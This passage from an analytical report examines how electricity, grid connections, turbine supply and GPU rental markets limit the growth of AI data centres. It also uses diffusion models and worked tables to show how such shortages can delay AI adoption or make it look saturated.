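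PJM expects the 4% shortfall to leave it with thinner reserves and more risk in 2027, though it does not make blackouts inevitable. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that the next auction did no better, with a shortfall of 6,831 MW and the same 14.4% margin. The price reached the legal maximum of $325 per megawatt per day, more than eleven times the price for 2024/25, yet new plants and upgrades to old ones contributed only 525 MW.

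The accredited supply on offer rose by 3,447 MW between the two auctions, mostly because PJM raised its ratings of existing plants and their owners held back less capacity. The requirement rose by 3,613 MW. Forecast peak demand rose by only 1,375 MW, but the ratio that converts peak demand into required capacity also went up. The shortfall is therefore sensitive to PJM's model. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt that model for SemiAnalysis and argue that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Even if they are right, there is little sign of the new power stations that PJM would need for several more gigawatts of data centres.

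PJM's surplus had disappeared before the AI boom began. Plant owners there closed about 54 GW of generation between 2011 and 2023, mainly old coal plants. New gas plants replaced much of it and demand was flat, so reserves stayed healthy until data centres arrived.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that nationwide headroom in the United States will turn negative in 2027. They expect about 15 GW of net new accredited capacity a year, for all customers, and 21 GW of new data centres in 2026. Comparing these figures overstates the gap, because data centres seldom use all the capacity they have reserved. Research cited in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) found that very large data centres used an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity over a year, and smaller shared ones 57%.

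### Why solar panels and batteries count for less

SemiAnalysis expects American developers to add more than 20 GW of solar and more than 20 GW of batteries a year, measured by rated output, but less than 10 GW of gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027. Solar and batteries add much less accredited capacity than rated output.

All the solar panels in a region produce at roughly the same hours. Suppose that on a hot day demand is 100 GW at 4 pm, 96 GW at 6 pm and 92 GW at 8 pm. Solar panels run at 60% of their rated output at 4 pm, 30% at 6 pm and zero at 8 pm. Other power stations have to supply the rest:

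| Solar installed (GW) | Needed from other plants at 4 pm (GW) | At 6 pm (GW) | At 8 pm (GW) | Highest need (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96 | 92 | 100 |
| 10 | 94 | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| 20 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
| 30 | 82 | 87 | 92 | 92 |

The first 10 GW of solar reduces the highest need by 6 GW, so planners could count it at 60% of its rated capacity. The next 10 GW reduces that need by only 2 GW, and the third 10 GW by nothing, because the highest need now comes after sunset. In some congested parts of Texas, planners already count additional solar at about zero. Solar also does little to meet PJM's winter peak, which comes around dawn.

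Batteries can move solar power into the evening, but they run down. A four-hour battery rated at 1 GW stores 4 GWh, so it can cover a 1 GW shortage for four hours, but only half of a 1 GW shortage that lasts eight. Once a region has enough four-hour batteries to cover brief shortages, the remaining risk comes from long ones, such as those caused by cold spells, and each additional four-hour battery does less to prevent shortages.

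Gas plants lose some of their rating too, because they break down and can run short of fuel. PJM rates its benchmark gas turbine at 77%.

Even where more solar panels add no accredited capacity, they still produce cheap energy over the year.

### Waiting for studies, lines and equipment

A developer who wants grid power usually applies to the local utility or grid operator, which studies whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, someone has to pay for upgrades, order the equipment and do the construction. The IEA reports waits of five to ten years for a connection in many jurisdictions.

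Speculative requests lengthen connection queues, as in Texas, because engineers have to study them along with the serious ones. Power stations need connection studies too. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* puts the worldwide queue at more than 2,500 GW, counting power stations, storage and large users such as data centres.

Connection paperwork is no longer the main obstacle to building power stations in PJM. A power station due to open by June 2027 probably entered PJM's queue between 2015 and 2021, but PJM now aims to process new applications in one to two years. Projects totalling about 57 GW have finished their studies and received or signed a connection agreement, though many still aren't being built. Since 2020, developers have cancelled signed agreements for about 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of gas plants, because of trouble with permits, equipment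 or finance.

Equipment has become much slower to obtain. The SemiAnalysis figures below compare lead times in 2026 with the historical norm:

| Item | Before | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | About 18 months | 3–4 years |
| Transformer for a power station | About 18 months | 3–4 years |
| Complete gas power station | About 2 years | At least 4 years |

The IEA gives lead times of two to three years for transformers in general and about five years for gas turbines. The most efficient gas plants, which use their waste heat to drive a second turbine, can take up to six years from planning to operation.

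Turbine makers can produce 50 to 60 GW a year. American buyers ordered about 54 GW in 2025, and buyers elsewhere accounted for nearly 60% of the market, so worldwide orders must have been around 130 GW, more than two years' worth of production.

Only about 10% of the American orders were for turbines that would power data centres directly. Another 24 GW of orders were for states where data centres already use a lot of power or are growing fast, so buyers probably placed some of them in anticipation of data-centre demand too. But utilities also ordered many turbines for states with few data centres, which suggests that turbines would be scarce even without AI.

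Some of the turbine orders may be as speculative as the requests to connect data centres. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes buyers who have paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them. Some resell their place in the factory's schedule. In one public deal, the buyer paid 16% more than the turbine's fixed price, or 46% more with all costs included. Reselling gets turbines to buyers who can use them sooner but doesn't increase the number of turbines.

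Transmission lines are harder to get, even for buyers willing to pay more, because each one needs a route and the agreement of many authorities. In PJM's 2028/29 auction, late upgrades already greatly changed the amount of power that PJM could count on sending into several areas, including the Dominion zone, which contains northern Virginia's data centres. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect the next big wave of American line building until the 2030s.

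These waits can overlap, but one late component can delay a whole connection. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a data centre 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without penalty, because a transformer or high-voltage breaker is unavailable.

### Power plants at the data centre

On-site generation, also called behind-the-meter power, avoids much of this wait. Nearly all of it burns or converts natural gas. Holbrook and colleagues describe three main technologies:

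| Technology | Typical size of one unit | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Tens of MW to about 400 MW | Large output from few machines | First free factory slots are after 2030 |
| Piston engines | 0.5–20 MW | Less competition from utilities, and many makers | Installation needs electricians, whom the data centre also needs |
| Fuel cells | Many small units | Little air pollution, so easier permits | Little experience at gigawatt scale |

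The shortage of turbines has drawn in other suppliers. The number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres rose from 12 in 2025 to 22 by September 2026. The engine maker INNIO plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year to around 10 GW by 2030. An OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which was about to open in September, will run on more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each.

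Those engines total over 2.1 GW, for 1.4 GW of computers. Cooling accounts for part of the difference, and most of the rest is spare capacity to cover breakdowns and maintenance. An isolated data centre needs its own spares because it can't draw on a grid's hundreds of other plants when an engine stops.

Suppose a data centre needs 1,000 MW from 100 MW turbines that are each available 95% of the time and fail independently.

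| Turbines | Extra plant | Hours a year without full power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 3,515 |
| 13 | 30% | 27 |
| 15 | 50% | 0.5 |

If each turbine is available 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all ten turbines at a site with no spares are available is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. With fifteen turbines, at least six would have to be out at once before the computers lost any power. In a more detailed analysis, the IEA estimates that a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generating capacity or more to be as reliable as a grid in an advanced economy. Assuming independent failures is optimistic, because a break in the only gas pipeline would stop every turbine.

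AI companies may accept less reliability. Meta aims for power 99% of the time at many of its own AI data centres, which allows 88 hours of interruption a year. In the example, meeting that target still takes thirteen turbines, down from fifteen. Leaving out the separate backup generators, which cost about $1 million per megawatt, saves more.

AI computing is also difficult for a small power plant to supply because its demand can change faster than turbines can respond. Thousands of chips may start or finish a calculation together, and the IEA cites a data-centre block whose demand rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A turbine derived from an aircraft engine needs about five minutes to start, and can then change its output by about half its capacity per minute. Batteries or other fast-responding equipment must cover the difference. xAI added 150 MW of batteries at its first Memphis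 site after the turbines there had trouble matching the computers' changing demand.

All this makes on-site power expensive. Large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour for grid electricity. The IEA calculates that on-site gas power costs more than typical grid power in much of the United States, even with cheap gas and turbines that are available 95% of the time. At 85% availability, on-site gas power costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour.

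### Two forecasts of on-site power

The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation capacity at data centres worldwide by 2030. SemiAnalysis's June report points to more than 40 GW of data centres with on-site power by 2028 in the United States alone.

The gap between the two figures is wider than it looks because they measure different things. The IEA's figure is the capacity of the power plants, including spares. The IEA thinks these plants would serve only 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand. The SemiAnalysis figure is for the data centres themselves, which would need 52 to 68 GW of generating capacity if that capacity had to exceed their demand by 30 to 70%.

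Much of the remaining gap comes from how many data centres the forecasters expect. In the IEA's central case, manufacturers add about 20 GW of AI servers a year worldwide by 2030, not counting their cooling. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to be adding 84 GW of data-centre capacity of all kinds a year by then. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 52 GW of new American capacity in 2028 is much closer to SemiAnalysis's than to the IEA's.

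Forecasters also disagree about the share of data centres that the grid can serve. The IEA thinks that on-site plants could cover 6 to 13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity to 2030. SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to supply well over half of new capacity from 2028, because it expects the grid to have no spare capacity left.

The IEA and SemiAnalysis base these shares on different evidence. The IEA used satellite images to follow 63 planned plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, the images showed no construction for three quarters of that capacity, and the completed part had not grown in a year. SemiAnalysis counts binding equipment orders, and by September it had found 75 GW. About 20 GW of that was ordered in the second quarter of 2026, after the IEA's images were taken. Allowing for spares, 75 GW of plant could serve 44 to 58 GW of demand, which is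 consistent with the forecast of 40 GW if nearly all of the plant is built in time.

An order is stronger evidence than an announcement, but the buyer still needs finance, permits, gas and workers. Changes like those at the New Mexico campus can delay a project by years even when it has a tenant. The Nexus Hubbard campus has applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW of generation but has contracted only enough gas to run about 750 MW.

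SemiAnalysis expects about 3 GW of American computing capacity to be running on on-site power by the end of 2026. Reaching 40 GW by the end of 2028 would require about 13 times as much. If half of the 52 GW that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2028 had on-site power, that year would add 26 GW, and 2027 would have to add another 11 GW. This is possible, but only if almost no projects are late.

But the IEA's range looks too low. If on-site capacity only doubled every year from 3 GW, in 2029 it would pass 20 GW, the top of the IEA's range for demand served. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in a dramatic forecast, but the orders would have to be badly wrong for the IEA's lower figure to hold. The total seems most likely to fall between the two forecasts and to reach 40 GW after 2028.

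### Paying for speed

The high cost of on-site power matters less to AI data centres than it would to most industries, because the data centre itself costs far more than the power plant. According to the IEA, a modern AI data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including its computers. Holbrook and colleagues put the power plant for an isolated 1 GW site at about $5 billion.

A 1 GW data centre that uses 70% of its capacity on average consumes 6.1 TWh a year. If on-site power costs $200 per megawatt-hour and grid power $60, using on-site power costs the owner about $860 million more a year. The building and its computers cost $8 billion to $10 billion a year when spread over five years, so on-site power raises the total by roughly a tenth.

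Waiting could cost much more. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a gigawatt of computing can earn $100 billion a year from selling the use of AI models, enough to pay for its power plant in less than three weeks. This assumes very profitable use at current prices, and most data centres surely earn less. But even with a tenth of that revenue, and only half of it profit, a year's delay would cost $5 billion, enough to cover the extra cost of on-site power for almost six years.

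Grid capacity charges are even less of a deterrent. At PJM's maximum price, a 1 GW data centre would pay about $110 million a year for capacity. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from PJM's last four auctions. Households and other businesses pay much of that bill, and the rise is harder for them to absorb.

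This is the best argument that electricity will delay AI but not stop it. A firm that can pay several times the usual price for power has many alternatives, including engines, fuel cells, batteries and sites near an existing power station. High prices also lead manufacturers to expand, as the engine makers are doing. The IEA similarly expects physical limits to slow growth until about 2030 and then ease.

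This argument has two weak points. For the first few years, money mostly moves equipment from one buyer to another. If an AI company pays extra for a turbine that a utility wanted, its data centre opens sooner but the grid's shortage lasts longer. On-site power is also not certain to be faster. SemiAnalysis reports that most developers want it running in 2027 or 2028, while grid connections often slip towards 2030, but the IEA warns that permits, pipelines and turbine orders could take up the time saved.

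### Connections that allow cuts at peak times

A data centre can also get power sooner by agreeing to use less of it when the grid is under strain. Utilities build lines and power stations for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most of the time they have spare capacity. With a flexible connection, also called a non-firm connection, the data centre uses that capacity and cuts its demand when it runs short. It can postpone some computing work, move it elsewhere, or switch to batteries and generators.

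If a 1 GW data centre with no other source of power cuts its use by a quarter for 100 hours a year, it loses 0.3% of its yearly computing. If the computers and building cost $9 billion a year, the share left idle during those hours costs about $26 million, far less than a year's delay would cost.

Under PJM's method for 2027/28, each gigawatt of peak demand requires 926 MW of accredited capacity, but a data centre that could stop drawing power whenever a shortage threatened would require almost none. Making about 7 GW of demand interruptible in this way would eliminate the 6,517 MW shortfall, provided PJM's forecast had already counted it as ordinary demand.

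Texas has begun to offer connections of this kind. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a 1,000 MW data centre with its own new generators can connect if it never takes more than, for example, 100 MW from the grid. A 150 MW data centre without generators can connect at full size if the grid operator, ERCOT, may reduce it to 100 MW when the lines are overloaded. The limit goes away as new lines open. The first arrangement lets a larger data centre start within the limits of the existing lines, but ERCOT stresses that it does not speed up the connection itself.

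PJM is taking similar steps. In July, its board proposed a special auction to buy more capacity and a way to cut data centres' electricity use (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). By early August, PJM had sent the auction plan to the federal regulator and told it that data-centre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

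The IEA estimates that flexible connections and technology that gets more out of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 GW of the 2,500 GW of projects in grid connection queues worldwide. Many of these projects may never need the capacity. SemiAnalysis agrees that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts in the United States but doubts this will happen quickly, because the rules and contracts are not ready.

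Data-centre customers would also have to accept the interruptions. PJM describes more than 90% of data-centre demand as continuous, and it wants better evidence of how far AI computing can adjust its power use. A service that answers customers' requests is harder to pause than a training run. A cut that is easy for three hours on a summer evening may be hard to sustain through several days of winter cold, when batteries run down and generators need more fuel.

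### China and Europe

Not every country shares the American electricity shortage. In 2025 the IEA projected that data-centre electricity use in China would rise by around 175 TWh, or 170%, between 2024 and 2030. China's "East Data, West Compute" programme directs computing towards western provinces, where land and energy are more plentiful, and the country is upgrading its fibre-optic network to support it. In 2025 China registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Senior officials, including the president, have nevertheless warned against building too many data centres, and developers have cancelled many projects. This suggests that a lack of electricity was not the main problem, at least for those projects.

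Europe's growth is slower, at around 45 TWh, or 70%, over the same period. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Developers have planned projects equal to 2.3 times existing capacity, but the IEA considers energy constraints a critical obstacle to building them.

On-site gas is also less attractive in Europe, where gas cost about $12 per million British thermal units in 2025, three times the price in the IEA's American example. On-site power as reliable as a local grid would cost $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour, while industrial users in the EU pay $150 on average. The IEA considers this a key reason why almost all on-site gas projects are in the United States. But the premium of $40 to $150 is no larger than the one an isolated site in Texas may pay over the local grid price, so an AI company in a hurry could afford it in Europe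 too.

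## How a shortage of computing changes the adoption curve

A shortage of chips, data centres or electricity leaves AI users with less computing than they want. In a February essay for Citadel Securities, Flight concluded that physical capital and energy would keep the economic use of AI "bounded", but this leaves open how a shortage would affect adoption. It may delay adoption, so that people who want AI get it later. It may lower the ceiling on adoption, if some people give up and never return. It may also change who gets the computing, for example when a large AI company outbids a start-up. One shortage can have all three effects, but only a lower ceiling reduces adoption permanently.

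### Waiting or giving up

The Bass model assumes that everyone who wants a product can get it. Jain, Mahajan and Muller (1991), in *Innovation Diffusion in the Presence of Supply Restrictions*, added a waiting list:

dA/dt = (p + q₁A/K + q₂N/K)(K − A − N) − cA

dN/dt = cA

N is the number of users, A the number of people waiting, and K the number who will eventually want the product. Each year the supplier serves a share c of the waiting list, so the average wait is 1/c years. As before, p is the rate at which people ask for the product independently. The influence of people still waiting is q₁, and that of existing users is q₂.

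If people on the waiting list recommend the product as much as users do, q₁ equals q₂ and requests follow the ordinary Bass curve. The shortage then delays deliveries without reducing demand.

Jain and colleagues fitted the model to telephones in Israel, where a single company installed every line and the average wait was 3.7 years. They estimated q₁ at −0.31, which suggests that people on the waiting list put others off applying. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.26 either way.

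Nobody in this model gives up, which is reasonable when there is no other supplier. Ho, Savin and Terwiesch (2002), in *Managing Demand and Sales Dynamics in New Product Diffusion Under Supply Constraint*, let customers leave the queue:

D = S + W + L

dL/dt = lW

dD/dt = (p + qS/K)(K − D)

D is the number of people who have asked for the product so far. Of these, S have received it, W are waiting and L have given up. People give up after waiting 1/l years on average. Sales cannot exceed what the factory makes. Only people who have the product attract imitators, so a shortage also slows the growth of demand.

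Take the typical values of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, and a factory that can supply 3% of the market each year:

| Supply and customers | Adoption after 10 years | After 16 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited supply | 81% | 98% | 100% |
| 3% a year, everyone waits | 30% | 48% | 100% |
| 3% a year, nobody waits | 30% | 48% | 62% |

Half the market has asked for the product after 8.7 years when supply is limited, compared with 6.5 years when it is unlimited. For the first 16 years, adoption is the same whether customers wait or leave, because the factory sells everything it makes. A forecaster could not tell from those years' adoption figures whether the shortage was delaying adoption or lowering its ceiling.

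Ho and colleagues also proved that when customers are more impatient, the seller loses more of them and the shortage ends sooner, so a queue can disappear because people have left it.

### Where AI differs

When computing is short, AI companies can give each user less instead of turning people away, as in the invented company whose 800 users shared a limited supply of tokens. Everyone still counts as an adopter and can still recommend the product, so adoption can continue on schedule while each person uses the product less than they otherwise would. Demand for computing also keeps growing, which can make the shortage worse. But poor service might put people off, as the wait for a telephone apparently did in Israel.

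A second difference is that a telephone line is installed once, while an AI user needs computing every day. Existing users who start running agents compete with new users for the same chips. A company could protect its existing customers by closing sign-ups, but studies of physical products reach different conclusions about whether to hold back sales. Ho and colleagues found that a firm earns most by immediately selling every unit it can. They contrast this with *Diffusion of Innovations Under Supply Constraints*, in which holding back could be better.

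A data centre also can't save Sunday night's idle computing for Monday morning, the way a factory can build up stock before a launch. AI providers can therefore run short of computing at busy times and have plenty at others.

### How long a shortfall lasts

The length of a delay depends on the size of the shortfall and on how fast supply grows. Suppose demand for computing triples every year and supply grows 2.2-fold, starting from the same level:

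| Year | Demand | Supply | Unmet demand | Delay before supply reaches that year's demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 27% | 0.4 years |
| 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 46% | 0.8 years |
| 3 | 27 | 10.6 | 61% | 1.2 years |
| 4 | 81 | 23.4 | 71% | 1.6 years |

The delay is the logarithm of the ratio of demand to supply, divided by the logarithm of supply's yearly growth factor. In year 2, that is ln(9/4.84) / ln(2.2), or 0.8 years.

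Nearly half of demand goes unmet in year 2, but the delay is less than ten months because supply is growing fast. If supply grew by only 10% a year, the same shortfall would take six and a half years to make up. A shortage of something that expands slowly, such as transmission lines, can therefore delay adoption much longer than an equally large shortage of chips.

The delay gets longer every year in this example because demand keeps tripling. If demand levelled off at 81 in year 4, supply would catch up 1.6 years later and use would reach the same ceiling. The ceiling would be lower only if supply stopped growing first, if frustrated users left for good, or if computing stayed so expensive that people remained cheaper for some tasks.

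Efficiency gains can close the gap. Suppose the threefold growth is in the number of tasks, and each task needs less computing every year. Supply keeps up if the computing per task falls by 27% a year (a factor of 3/2.2, or 1.36). Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone cut the cost by a factor of about 3 a year. If gains of that size began in year 2, after the shortfall had reached 46%, supply would catch up in just over nine months.

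Efficiency gains reduce the shortfall only if the demand figure does not already include them. Cheaper AI also attracts more use. If lower costs led users to run nine times as many tasks each year, a threefold annual efficiency gain would leave demand for computing tripling as before, and the shortfall would keep growing.

### Epoch AI's lead-time model

Supply may not keep growing 2.2-fold a year. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth would slow because larger projects take longer. A company could rent up to $30 million of computing almost immediately, but $300 billion of computing might require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold increases, so each one adds about a year to the lead time.

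Longer lead times slow growth if investors commit money in stages. Few would risk a trillion dollars before seeing what the previous hundred billion had earned, and bigger projects take longer to produce results.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth in 5.3 years, around the end of 2030. After allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035.

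At one year per tenfold increase, going from $15 billion to $1 trillion would add only 1.8 years. A five-year delay requires each stage of investment to wait for the one before, so that the extra time accumulates. Each stage is a 2.2-fold increase, about a third of a tenfold increase, so it takes about four months longer than the last. The first five stages take 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 years, and the last part-stage takes 0.9. The total is 10.2 years, which gives a date in late 2035.

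Epoch AI was unsure about the size of the effect. It suggested that each tenfold increase might add four months "instead of 8 months", although its main estimate was about a year. The same calculation gives very different dates for these values:

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Date of $1 trillion in computing |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | Mid-2032 |
| 8 months | Early 2034 |
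| 1 year | Late 2035 |

Epoch AI gave other reasons its estimate of the delay could be wrong. The delay could be shorter if investors learned to predict returns without waiting for a finished product, developers applied for permits before raising money, governments paid for faster construction, or robots eventually sped up building. It could also be longer if Epoch AI had missed a bottleneck. Epoch AI was still confident that lead times would slow growth to some extent.

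Growth since then shows no clear slowdown, but it is too early to expect one. The model predicts 2.7-fold growth in the first 18 months, compared with 3.3-fold without longer lead times. The IEA's satellite data showed large AI data centres more than tripling their capacity in 18 months, which is closer to the faster path. However, that period began before Epoch AI's forecast, and the data cover the whole industry. The difference should be much easier to see by mid-2028, when the model predicts 5.6-fold growth with longer lead times and 10.6-fold without them.

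The assumption that investors wait between stages already looks doubtful. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists agreements for up to 5 GW with Amazon and 5 GW with Google. At the IEA's estimate of $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, 10 GW of data centres for one AI company would cost $400 billion to $500 billion. SpaceX is building 3 GW and expects to find customers once the capacity is ready, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

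One reason for this confidence is that revenue from existing products has grown quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter. Investors could see that growth before the next data centre was built. But an agreement to build a data centre does not guarantee that it will be finished, and a fall in revenue could make investors cautious again.

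### Who got the computing in 2025 and 2026

For most of 2025, cloud companies had chips to spare and competed for customers. In December, *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reported that H100 rents had dropped from $8 an hour to between $2.85 and $3.50 as more than 300 providers entered the market. By then demand was already recovering. SemiAnalysis found that the rent on a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

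By early 2026, customers often could not get chips even by paying more. Chips available by the hour had sold out, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 Hopper chips, a tiny order for an AI company, half the providers it asked had none. Some customers sublet parts of the clusters they had rented. SemiAnalysis helps buyers and sellers find each other, so it knows this market well but also benefits from interest in it.

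Long contracts largely determined who got chips. The biggest AI developers rent 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity at a time, usually for four or five years. Cloud companies like these deals because they can borrow against the promised rent. The developers also renewed their contracts for older chips, so those chips didn't become available to others. 华尔街见闻 reports that such contracts took up almost all new capacity for much of 2026, and that smaller AI companies could hardly find capacity to rent for shorter periods.

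Until November, SpaceX's small customers also paid at least a quarter more than its large ones to rent the same kind of chip. SpaceX then cut its rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The new price was roughly what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid.

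AI companies rationed use by time of day and by subscription. In March 2026, Anthropic doubled how much people could use its AI model, Claude, in a five-hour session, but only outside the busiest six hours of each weekday (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Later that month, it made the session allowance run out faster during those six hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that about 7% of users would hit limits they had not hit before. Subscribers to the Pro plan were the most affected, while only around 2% of those on the much larger Max 20x plan would notice the change. Weekly limits stayed the same, so the change mainly moved use to quieter hours.

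Anthropic loosened its usage limits when it obtained more computing. On 6 May, it announced that it would take all the capacity of SpaceX's first Memphis data centre, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic simultaneously doubled the five-hour limits for its coding agent, Claude Code, and ended the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic said that the new capacity would directly benefit these subscribers.

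*Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the five-hour limits on Codex and its ChatGPT Work product after releasing GPT-5.6, then restored them for Plus subscribers on 25 August to manage its computing capacity. Subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan kept unlimited sessions.

Rationing reduced how much people used AI at busy times, especially people on cheaper plans. Surveys of adoption would have missed nearly all of it, because a programmer who hits a usage limit at ten in the morning and has to wait until the afternoon is still a daily user of AI.

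In late 2026, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, was looking for outside chips to answer requests to Grok, so that the company could use all the unrented capacity at its second Memphis data centre for training (华尔街见闻).

### Telling a shortage from saturation

A supply limit can make adoption flatten long before demand does. Consider the logistic curve used earlier, with a ceiling of 80% of firms and a midpoint in year 5, and suppose that providers turn away firms they cannot serve:

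| Year | Firms that want AI (%) | Firms that supply allows (%) | Observed adoption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 21.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 58.5 | 26 | 26 |
| 7 | 70.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 | 76.2 | 80 | 76.2 |

In year 6, nearly a third of all firms want AI and can't get it. A forecaster would see that annual growth had fallen from 20% to 8% since the year before, and a straight line through those two growth rates would give an adoption ceiling of about 27%. Adoption almost doubles the next year, when new capacity opens. If providers rationed use per person instead, the same false levelling-off would appear in tokens per user.

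A shortage of supply also held back telephone adoption in Israel. Between 1969 and 1979, the telephone company installed a steady 44,000 or so lines a year. People were still waiting for lines, although such a steady rate can look like a sign of a mature market. Installations later rose to 105,000 a year.

Forecasters can use prices, queues and idle capacity to tell the two situations apart:

| Sign | Shortage | Saturation |
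|---|---|---|
| Rent for the same chip | High or rising | Falling for large and small buyers |
| Waiting lists and usage limits | Long lists, and many users hitting limits | Short lists, and limits that few users reach |
| Idle capacity | Very little | Chips stand unused even at low rents |
| New capacity | Fills quickly | Use barely changes |

*Understanding Innovation Diffusion in the Presence of Supply Constraints and Price Feedback* applies the same idea to the Toyota Prius, a hybrid car that had waiting lists in the United States for years. In its model, waiting lists result from too much demand and discounts from too much supply.

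Each sign can mislead on its own. Token prices can fall even when every chip is busy, and average chip rents can rise just because newer chips join the average. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median listed rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but the chip models on offer changed in that time. Providers that rent by the hour change their listed prices only occasionally, so SemiAnalysis considers the share of their chips in use a better short-term measure of demand.

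The price difference between short and long contracts can show whether buyers and sellers expect a shortage to last. According to Flight, the hourly rate for immediate rental in mid-July 2026 was about 13% higher than the rate on a three-year contract for an H100, and 8% higher for the newer B200. This is consistent with an expectation that the shortage will ease, but it is weak evidence because a chip's rent should normally fall as it ages.

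By late 2026 the signs of a computing shortage had become mixed. Contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply", and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare servers. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, possibly because it needed less computing or had moved to better chips.

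Other evidence suggests an easing shortage rather than saturation. 华尔街见闻 reports that SemiAnalysis attributed the lower rents to new supply, including more than 600 megawatts from Nvidia's partners and about 300 megawatts made available by a change in American export rules. Buyers could now reserve 20,000 GB300 chips for February 2027. Musk said that rents for large, well-connected clusters were still rising and that rents had fallen mostly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips. SpaceX rents out computing, so Musk has an interest in high prices, but the company was also trying to rent more itself.

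Prices were also falling from a very high level. SpaceX asked about $5 an hour for the H200s that Anthropic was giving up, which was 23% below the going rate but more than twice the one-year rent for an H100 in March. The H200 is a better chip of the same generation, but the improvement is too small to explain that difference. The B200's rent even rose 4.7% in the last full week of November, while the B300's fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

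Servers can sit idle during a shortage when long contracts commit chips to companies that do not need them. A start-up that reserved too many chips during the rush of early 2026 may have spare servers while another company cannot find a large enough cluster. Subletting would put the spare servers to use without any new chips. The 3 GW of capacity that SpaceX is building will test demand more directly, because much of it is meant for short rentals and has no long-term tenant to pay for it if users stay away.

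## How forecasts based on current conditions have failed

AI chips were plentiful for most of 2025 and very scarce in early 2026, and by November 2026 the shortage was easing. In both years, a forecaster who expected January's conditions to last would have been wrong by December. Every forecast has to start from the present, but forecasters can carry forward different parts of it, and each tends to cause a different error:

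| Carried forward | Assumption | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | Next year's gain will equal this year's | Too low while growth continues |
| Today's growth rate | The percentage growth will continue | Too high once growth slows, too low if it speeds up |
| Today's bottleneck | Whatever is scarce now will stay scarce | Too low once suppliers have had time to respond |
| Today's announced plans | Everything announced will open on time | Too high |

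Suppose a country added 10 GW of data centres this year, 50% more than last year. Its equipment suppliers can support 12 GW a year, and developers have announced 40 GW for the year after next. The forecast for that year would be 10 GW if additions were assumed to stay at this year's level, 22.5 GW if they were assumed to keep growing by 50% a year, 12 GW if they were assumed to be limited by current equipment supply, and 40 GW if developers were assumed to build everything they have announced.

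### Today's level: solar power

In 2000, the IEA expected the world to have 18 GW of solar capacity in total by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The world installed roughly that much in 2010 alone, and 109 GW in 2019.

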